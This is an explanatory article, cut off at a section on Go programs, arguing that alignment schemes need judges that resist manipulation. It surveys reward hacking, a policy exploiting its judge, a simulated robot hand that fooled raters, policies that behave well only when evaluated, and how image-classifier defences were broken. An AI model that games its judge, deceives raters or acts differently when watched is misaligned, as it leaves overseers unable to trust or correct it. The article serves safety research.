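# Adversarial robustness as a requirement for scalable alignment

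## Why an alignment scheme needs a judge that resists manipulation

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. For most tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing an honest summary, nobody can write that intention down as a formula. So developers have the model's outputs scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, whatever scores its outputs is the *judge*, and the score is the *reward*.

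The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and say which is better. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second neural network, the *reward model*, on those comparisons and use it to score the policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the reward, often by following written instructions.

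Both methods assume a judge that can tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* covers attempts to keep that assumption true once the policy is more capable than the judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the problem as how to reliably supervise an AI system whose abilities may exceed those of its evaluator. Many proposals help a human judge by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before the person decides, or by having AI assistants check parts of work that is too long or technical for one reader.

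All these schemes use the judge's approval as a stand-in for quality, so they need a robust judge. An *adversarial example* is an input chosen to make a system err, even though the system handles ordinary inputs well. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a system performs on such inputs. Image recognition researchers usually imagine a human attacker who picks the input. In alignment, the training process can find such inputs without an attacker, because a procedure that searches for high scores will settle on an undeserved high score as readily as a deserved one. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the judge instead of doing the task better.

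A procedure's *optimisation pressure* is how hard it pushes for a high score. A mild form is *best-of-N*, which draws N outputs from the policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. To limit the change, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original model. It is zero when the two give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours outputs the original model would rarely produce. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the judge's scores have some basis.

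### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Take a judge with a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it accepts one bad answer in a hundred as good. That sounds like an excellent judge. Now let a policy that cannot do the task at all produce 100 bad answers, and keep any answer that passes. If the judge's errors are independent of one another, each answer has a 0.99 chance of rejection, and the chance that at least one gets through is

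1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

With 500 answers the figure is above 99%. The judge is as accurate as before, but the final answer is no longer typical, because the procedure selected it for passing the judge's check.

A policy that sometimes succeeds does better, but only up to a limit. Suppose it answers correctly with probability *p*, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. The correct share of the accepted answers is then *p* / (*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). However many samples are drawn, a policy that is right one time in ten is right about 92% of the time after filtering, and one that is right one time in a hundred is right about half the time.

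*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this ceiling in programming tasks. A standard benchmark's short test suites served as the judge, and a much longer hidden suite determined which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the short tests, those by weaker models failed the long ones more often than those by stronger models. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. With a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard tasks, where correct answers are rare and the ceiling is therefore low.

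The 63% figure assumes that a judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges in reinforcement learning, reports that judges' errors tend to occur together. In one study, nine leading language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. The 63% figure is too pessimistic for questions where the judge has no weakness the policy can reach, because a hundred attempts then produce no false acceptance. On other questions, one property of an answer fools the judge every time, and adding more judges of the same sort hardly helps.

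A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) formalises how a reward model can be accurate on average but unsafe to optimise. A reward model may have a very small average error over its training distribution. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may lie where the data were thin. The theorem concerns *regret*, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by the true standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. A data distribution counts as safe if every reward model with average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

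If the data cover every possible answer, a small enough ε guarantees safety. But the bound on ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case in the data, and for anything like language that probability is close to zero. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers can take many styles, and some, such as one with an emoji in place of every space, hardly occur in the data. The reward model can score that style highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the policy can then adopt it.

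A more negative companion result is that no choice of training data is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose outputs do not overlap. The data must divide their weight among these policies, so at least one gets a share no larger than ε, and a reward model can be badly wrong there while its average error stays within the limit. For an average error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. A penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens this kind of result but does not eliminate it. As Fluri notes, these worst-case results establish that a bad reward model with a low average error exists, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

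In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined whether a simplified reward can be imperfect but harmless to optimise. They call a stand-in reward *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, this can hold for two reward functions only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. With any informative but imperfect judge, there is therefore some way to gain approval while doing worse work. The proof does not establish whether a given training run will find it.

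### Why training is worse than sampling

In resampling, the hundredth answer has the same chance of fooling the judge as the first. Training changes this because it makes an answer that passes more likely next time, whether or not it deserved to pass. The false positive rate that developers measured at the start therefore no longer holds at the end.

Suppose a judge makes random errors, with a false positive rate of ρ⁺ and a false negative rate of ρ⁻. A bad answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a good one earns 1 − ρ⁻. Common training methods compare each answer with others to the same question, so only the difference between these averages matters, which is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as this difference is positive, random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones still provides 60% of the signal an error-free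 judge would. Gupta and Joshi note that, in practice, such noise can also lower final performance when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy.

Errors that depend on a feature of the answer can do more damage than random ones, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect judge of arithmetic. They trained two small language models to add decimal numbers, setting the difficulty so that each model began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% under the perfect judge. Moderate random errors delayed learning but did little lasting damage. When the judge also accepted answers that were merely close, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so learning stalled because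 the reward no longer distinguished right answers from near misses.

The judge did worse when it accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", one of the models learned to open with it, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and levelled off at 64% correct. When the word was "python", the same model began writing code-like text that ended with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers that contain the word. If these answers are already common and tend to be worse than average, rewarding them lowers performance. If they tend to be better, performance stalls at a middling level. Rare words that appear in worse answers usually disappear before they affect performance.

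So the judge's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, the judge accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. It made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the outcome was worse. Consulting the perfect judge at every tenth step rescued most of the runs that had stalled, but the collapsing run needed it at every second step.

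Experiments like this use planted errors, and real judges' errors may be harder to find. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) came closer to a realistic judge while keeping the truth computable. Its model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. There were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute exactly which features settled each decision. One of the flawed judges gave credit if the features an explanation cited were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps of training against that judge, its score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The policy trained against the flawed judge had learned to pad its explanations, typically citing eight features when only three mattered.

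In the same experiments, a language-model judge did no harm and random noise only diluted what the policy learned, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers then repeated the padding experiment in ten more training runs with varied models and settings. The measured damage was above zero in all ten and statistically clear in seven, but its size varied in ways they could not explain.

A better score on a fixed test set does not show that a judge resists manipulation. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a language model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers performed strongly on a fixed set. When a policy trained against it, the reward kept rising and diverging from the verdicts of GPT-4o, the reference, until accuracy dropped and training collapsed. Neither the same model without fine-tuning nor a simple rule-based checker showed this instability.

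Gupta and Joshi conclude from cases like these that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The policy does not always do so. In one study, software tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward, but the rewarded errors did not grow over 800 steps. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

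### How the argument developed

Concern about systems gaming their judges predates RLHF for language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrated reward hacking with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. The paper described a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", and noted that the system is a potentially powerful agent while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond to attempts to game it. It added that a neural network used to provide the reward may be vulnerable to the kind of adversarial examples already found in image classifiers. One of its suggestions was to make the reward function itself an agent that searches for cases the system rates highly but people rate poorly. It also warned that resistance to adversarial examples would address only part of reward hacking.

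Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built a research programme on learned judges. In its central proposal, *recursive reward modelling*, a person trains a first assistant on a task simple enough to evaluate unaided, then uses that assistant to help evaluate a more capable second one, and so on. To judge a novel, the person might use assistants that summarise the plot and check the prose. The proposal relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, and it leaves open whether mistakes at one level grow at the next.

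The same paper reproduced an experiment on Atari games in which a new agent trained against a frozen reward model. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score plummeted. The paper called the question of whether reward models can be good enough in practice to prevent this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". It noted as a mitigating fact that an agent in a game has to bring about the deceptive situation by playing, whereas a researcher who attacks an image classifier can alter any pixel. A language model is less constrained than the game agent, since it writes the text that the judge reads.

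*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that systems that encode a stand-in for human goals "must become more adversarially robust", because another network tasked with maximising the stand-in is rewarded for finding its errors. The paper recommends regularly testing learned reward functions for exploitable loopholes. This made adversarial robustness, a field that had mostly dealt with outside attackers, part of the alignment problem.

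### FAR AI's argument of 2023

The fullest statement of the case is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay published in March 2023 by FAR AI, a nonprofit research group. The essay divides an alignment scheme into a *main system*, which acts in the world, and *helpers*, which train or check the main system. The main system corresponds to the policy. A helper is usually a judge, but it may also be a tool that looks for faults inside the main system.

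The essay argues that most alignment schemes depend on helpers that are machine-learning systems. It claims that attackers with moderate resources could exploit every such system known in 2023 that did a non-trivial task, with evidence mainly from image classifiers, language models and Go programs. Greater ability had not removed the problem, since the Go programs were already superhuman. The essay concludes that the helpers will probably be exploitable too, and that if the main system exploits them, the scheme will train or approve a system it should have corrected.

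How likely the main system is to exploit the helper depends on its ability and its incentive to do so. Its ability depends on how much computation it can use and how much access it has to the helper: whether it can only guess at the helper's workings, can query it repeatedly, or can read its code and internal parameters. Its incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal, because training then rewards exploiting the helper. The main system need not understand or intend the exploitation; according to the essay, the adversary may be a fairly stupid optimisation process. The risk behaves roughly like the product of ability and incentive, so strong ability with little incentive, or the reverse, yields a moderate risk. The essay calls its ratings subjective.

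| Alignment scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as recursive reward modelling and debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification built on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
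| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

RLHF rates high because training maximises exactly the reward model's score. People can correct the reward model with fresh labels during training, and this reply has its own literature, but the essay expressed doubt that they could always do so faster than the policy finds new errors. Scalable oversight receives the same rating, even though its purpose is to protect people from deception. It adds AI helpers between the person and the policy, but this gives no extra protection against an output that can fool both the person and the helpers.

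Imitation is less vulnerable to manipulation because a system that copies human demonstrations gains nothing by fooling a judge. Its nearest equivalent of reward hacking is fitting the examples too closely, but its performance stops at about the human level. *Iterated amplification* tries to go beyond that level. It starts with a model that imitates a person, lets that model answer harder questions by sending sub-questions to copies of itself, and then trains a new model on the combined answers. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies' weaknesses, since it has reason to avoid sub-questions that would make them fail. However, it is well able to exploit those weaknesses because it shares them. One corrupted answer could then spread through the whole tree of questions.

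The essay points out that even auditing tools face some pressure, though they seem the safest because they inspect a system after training and their verdict does not feed back into training. A company that has paid for a very expensive system is unlikely to discard it after one failed check; it will adjust the training and test again. Each attempt is another draw in the selection example above, so a check that misses one bad system in a hundred gets more chances to miss one.

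The essay also gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before *transformative AI* (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if an opponent could trick a system out of a tenth of its gains in a trade. These were personal estimates, made in early 2023 after nearly a decade of slow progress on image classifiers. Taken at face value, they imply an 80% chance that the helpers used to align the first transformative systems would be exploitable.

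How much it matters that a judge can be exploited depends on how much harm the exploits can do, and the essay offers a counterargument to its own position on this point. A reward model for a self-driving car might give 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for a crash. This model is exploitable, but the worst result is a car that drives in circles. A judge may therefore not need to be right everywhere, so long as it never rewards a disaster. That is a weaker requirement than full robustness, but it assumes that designers can say which outputs would be disastrous and that the judge recognises them under adversarial pressure.

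A second doubt is that adversarial examples look like plain incompetence, and incompetent systems seem unlikely to threaten anyone. The essay answers that a fooled helper is dangerous because it lets a capable main system come out of training with the wrong behaviour, even though the helper does no harm itself. It also presents schemes that tolerate weak helpers as more promising than making helpers robust. Some critics go further and argue that nobody should build an AI whose aim is to satisfy a grader.

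### Three kinds of failure

Poor behaviour after training against a judge can have three different causes, and robustness bears on each of them differently.

The learned judge may disagree with the person it stands in for. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models trained with RLHF that produced text the reward model scored very highly and human raters scored badly. In such cases people can still tell that the output is bad, so asking them exposes the fault. Adversarial robustness addresses this failure more directly than any other, because a robust reward model would keep agreeing with people on the outputs that training pushes the policy toward.

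Alternatively, the output may fool the person. The FAR AI essay mentions a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it had not. A more robust reward model would not fix this, because even a perfect model of the person's judgment would approve the output that fooled them. Hendrycks and colleagues expected such deception to arise without malice, because it helps a system win human approval. The person, together with any tools and assistants they use, has to become harder to fool. Scalable oversight aims to achieve this, but its assistants are learned models, so it too needs robust machine judges.

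The policy could also acquire aims of its own. The judge may then score every output correctly while the policy behaves well only because it is being evaluated. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen designing its cars to get past emissions monitors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already observed that a correct reward does not guarantee a policy that pursues it, and called the difference the *reward-result gap*. A robust training judge does not close this gap. Robustness can still help a little, because an audit that is hard to fool is more likely to detect such a policy, and a judge that never rewards deception gives the policy less practice at it.

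A reward model that has drifted from its raters, a rater who has been fooled, and a policy with aims of its own can look alike from outside, because each can produce high reward and bad conduct. Telling them apart takes a different measurement in each case. Drift can be detected by comparing the reward model's scores with fresh human ratings. Detecting a fooled rater requires an independent check of the facts, such as whether a robot hand is actually holding the object. If the policy has aims of its own, even a factual check on every training output may find nothing wrong, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour where it has no reason to expect a judge, or from its internal workings.

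## Image classifiers

An image classifier is one of the simplest judges. It labels a picture, and anyone who looks at the picture can tell whether the label is right. Researchers have attacked neural image classifiers since 2013 and have studied them more closely than any other learned judge, so this work provides the longest record of how hard robustness is to achieve. In these studies, a search program takes the place of the policy and looks for images that the classifier mislabels.

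### A change too small to notice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to a picture x (a list of pixel values) that would make a network f give it a chosen wrong label l. In symbols, they wanted the shortest r for which f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value staying within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but a standard optimisation routine approximated it and produced the wrong label for every network and picture they tried. In one test they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled the altered versions "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

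The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise so strong that people could hardly read them still left accuracy at 51%, while changes chosen by optimisation reduced it to zero at about a sixteenth of the size. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of pictures, which random sampling around a picture rarely hits but optimisation finds easily. A developer could therefore test a classifier on many noisy pictures without finding any.

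Different networks also share many of these pockets. Digit images altered to fool one small network fooled another network with fewer units 20% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as large never did. Some altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found fixed patterns that usually change the label when added to almost any photograph, and that work on several networks. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a substitute network without access to the real judge. Adding a second judge of the same type is also weak protection, much as Gupta and Joshi found for panels of language models.

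### The bounded-perturbation threat model

A *threat model* specifies what an attacker may do and know. In the usual one for images, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may add to the picture any change δ from the set

S = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}.

The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, ε is normally 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it is normally 4/255. A variant limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, written ‖δ‖₂. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter what a picture shows, so the original label is still correct and a program can score the attack without a person checking the label. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that the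 classifier gets right, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right under attack.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which means training the classifier on inputs found to fool it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it in the standard form:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

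Here f_θ is the classifier with adjustable parameters θ, (x, y) is a picture and its correct label drawn from the data D, and E is the average over such pairs. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on a picture. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss small on average. Ordinary training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero. If f is a reward model, the policy does the inner maximising, but it chooses a whole output instead of a small δ.

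Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack that improves δ over several steps. With ten steps, the usual number on CIFAR-10, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A poor approximation can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, and some networks scored higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The attack had used the correct label to construct its changes, and the networks had learned to recognise regularities in those changes without becoming hard to fool with other attacks.

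### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have not agreed on why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. One early explanation, which *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) traces to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. Suppose the score for a label is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of typical size m. An attacker who can change each value by ε can raise the score by about εmn by moving every value in the direction that increases it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and change the score by only about εm√n. A common ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so n is 150,528 and the attacker's change has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one.

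This arithmetic explains why adversarial changes fool a classifier more easily than random noise does. It also fits a result from Szegedy and colleagues, who fooled purely linear classifiers with changes about as small as those that fooled their networks. But it explains why attacks transfer between networks only if we also assume that separately trained networks end up with similar weights.

A second explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that small changes can overwrite. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) recounts the main evidence. Researchers slightly altered each picture in a set so that a network misclassified it, then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. The pictures looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them learned to classify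 ordinary pictures correctly. The small changes must therefore have carried information that holds for real photographs. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers some support. It averaged the changes that several networks produced for the same picture and found recognisable shapes, including a frog, but did not rule out other causes.

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A *feature* is a property the network tracks, such as the presence of fur, and the network represents it as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A network can track more features than it has dimensions if it lets the directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. When it reads off feature j it gets

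a_j + Σ_i≠j a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly and make their contributions add up.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small models that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made a more exact prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They calculated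 the best possible attack from the geometry of a small network's features and compared it with attacks found by search, which gave a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. As the feature geometry of separately trained networks converged, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

Superposition has the best causal evidence, but mainly from toy models. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they present it as a complement to the older accounts. The accounts are compatible because a network could store fragile but predictive patterns as overlapping directions. If either the second or the third explanation is right, the weakness comes from something that helps the network on ordinary pictures, so there is no reason to expect more ordinary training to remove it.

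### Defences published and broken

Besides adversarial training, researchers have tried detectors that reject suspicious images and filters meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking one defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so researchers have broken eight, nine, ten or thirteen in a single paper.

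Nicholas Carlini, who wrote several of those papers, describes how he broke one defence in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defence had appeared that year at a top computer security conference, and its classifier scored 92% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the published code, accuracy on a sample of pictures rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so the rise meant that the search was going in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

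Such failures usually involve the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error fastest. Most attacks follow it. A defence can make the gradient flat, random or misleading without fixing the classifier's mistakes, which is called *gradient masking*. Standard attacks then fail, so the defence looks strong. An *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence, gets around the masking. Carlini found the record surprising because image defences should be easy to check. Anyone who can train a network by following gradients can attack it the same way.

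In 2020 Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of all but one of more than fifty published models, often by over ten percentage points. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack and RobustBench as the standard evaluation. According to a copy of the leaderboard's documentation from about 2022 (Ecosyste.ms, *RobustBench*), defences may not use randomness or run an optimisation of their own, because such features often hamper attacks without making the classifier more robust.

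A fixed set of attacks cannot establish that a model is robust either. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Filters that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had looked promising, but their measured robustness collapsed once evaluators computed their gradients correctly and sampled their random behaviour often enough.

The same caution applies to any learned judge. If its developers report that their own attack failed, the judge may be robust or the attack may be weak, and with image classifiers the attack was very often weak. Finding weaknesses is also becoming automated. In early 2025, the best language-model agent that Carlini and colleagues tested had a success rate of 21% against 51 real defence implementations, and the models behind that figure are long out of date.

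### How robust the best classifiers are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Benchmark and limit ε | Best standard classifier, clean accuracy | Most robust classifier, clean accuracy | Most robust classifier, robust accuracy |
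|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

These figures are current as of July 2026, but the newest model among them dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of about 74%, so the record depends on which entries one counts. Robust accuracy improved slowly before 2024. The RobustBench documentation lists a 2019 model at 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and a 2021 model at 66.6%. Carlini recalls that the trend up to 2020 seemed to point to about 90% by the time of the talk.

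Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. None of the 186 models matched the best standard classifier, partly because robust models use older designs, so Bunzel also compared each with a standard model of the same design. Where an exact match existed, the robust model was on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. Tsipras and colleagues had shown in 2019 that some trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in a simplified problem. The explanations above suggest two reasons. A classifier that stops using fragile patterns loses real information, and one that stops packing features into shared directions can represent fewer features.

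A developer might still choose to train against a somewhat less accurate judge if it is harder to exploit, because the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues showed that errors a policy can learn to trigger do far more damage than random ones. But adversarial training does not always make a judge more robust to kinds of change it never trained on. On pictures covered in heavy artificial fog, three robust models in the RobustBench documentation scored between 22% and 39%, while a standard model scored 74%. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of corruption, though. Talluri also describes a study that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at various strengths. When each model was scored on the attack that hurt it most, accuracy was below random guessing.

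Could more computation close the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic data it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. E does not, and it corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own best model reached 73.7% after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time.

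The benchmark accounts for part of the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures their best model got wrong no longer clearly showed the original object, which made the "correct" label doubtful. Without those pictures, the model's score rises to 79.5%. The three human raters all belonged to the research team, and the forecast extends a curve for one family of networks by about nine orders of magnitude, so neither the 90% nor the 10³⁰ is precise. Still, the estimate makes it implausible that enlarging the 2024 methods alone would solve even this small problem, and Bartoldson and colleagues look instead to better algorithms and designs.

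### Certified defences

A certified defence is meant to end the cycle of attack and repair by proving that no attack of a given kind can succeed. The certificate for a picture is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the classifier's label. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at that radius. Unlike robust accuracy, it cannot fall when someone invents a better attack.

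The best-known method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. The classifier labels many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common label. A small shift of the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would take a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no shift of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the label. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. In practice p must be estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

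Adding more noise gives a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that DensePure, the leading certified method on ImageNet in 2022, had a clean accuracy of 84%. Its certified accuracy was 77.8% at one radius and 54.6% at three times that radius, where the changes to an image were still too small for people to see.

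The guarantee covers only the kind of change assumed in the proof, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not apply to a rotated picture or one with a sticker on it. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. The correct label for a benchmark picture is already known, but a judge in training receives new outputs whose quality nobody has checked. If the judge rates a bad output highly, a certificate would show only that it also rates very similar outputs highly. The software that produces the proofs can also be faulty. Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established verification programs.

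### From small pixel changes to unrestricted inputs

Attackers in the image threat model are stronger in one respect than most policies, because they can read the classifier's parameters, while a policy in training usually receives only scores. Carlini concedes in the talk that the field may have chosen too hard a problem, but defends the worst case as a useful test, arguing that if a determined attacker cannot make a system fail, a training process that searches at random will not either.

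In another respect, the image attacker is weaker than a policy, because it must keep every pixel within 8/255 of an original image. Researchers adopted this artificial limit so that a program could score the results. A policy can send the judge any output it can produce, not just imperceptible changes to a correctly judged answer. In the min-max formula, S would then contain every possible output, and the correct verdict y would have to be known for each, but supplying those verdicts is the judge's purpose. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reported in 2023 that no effective defence against such unrestricted inputs existed outside toy settings.

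Image classifiers that are robust to small changes can still fail to categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. The search for these pictures used only the classifiers' outputs and was not restricted to images near real photographs. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the pictures they were shown. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each classifier's label matched it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

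Those last figures understate how well the classifiers matched people. The two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice, and the average had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training had made all these networks resistant to small changes, but their boundaries between classes still differed from people's, and a search that was not limited to images close to real photographs could find the differences.

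Carlini notes that text might be easier to defend than images because a text input has far fewer degrees of freedom. However, checking a defence would be harder. Carlini can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, because nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful, as they do for whether a label is wrong. Even for images, where the problem is clearly defined, some 9,000 papers have brought only modest progress, so Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first.

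## Superhuman Go programs

Go programs have been stronger than any human for years, so they can be used to test whether superhuman ability brings robustness. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, people working on AI safety have often assumed that robustness will come with greater ability. Image classifiers are a weaker test because they still make mistakes on ordinary pictures, and their vulnerability to attack might only be a sign of immaturity. A system that far surpasses people at its task might have learned it too well to have such gaps.

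In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How a Go program chooses a move

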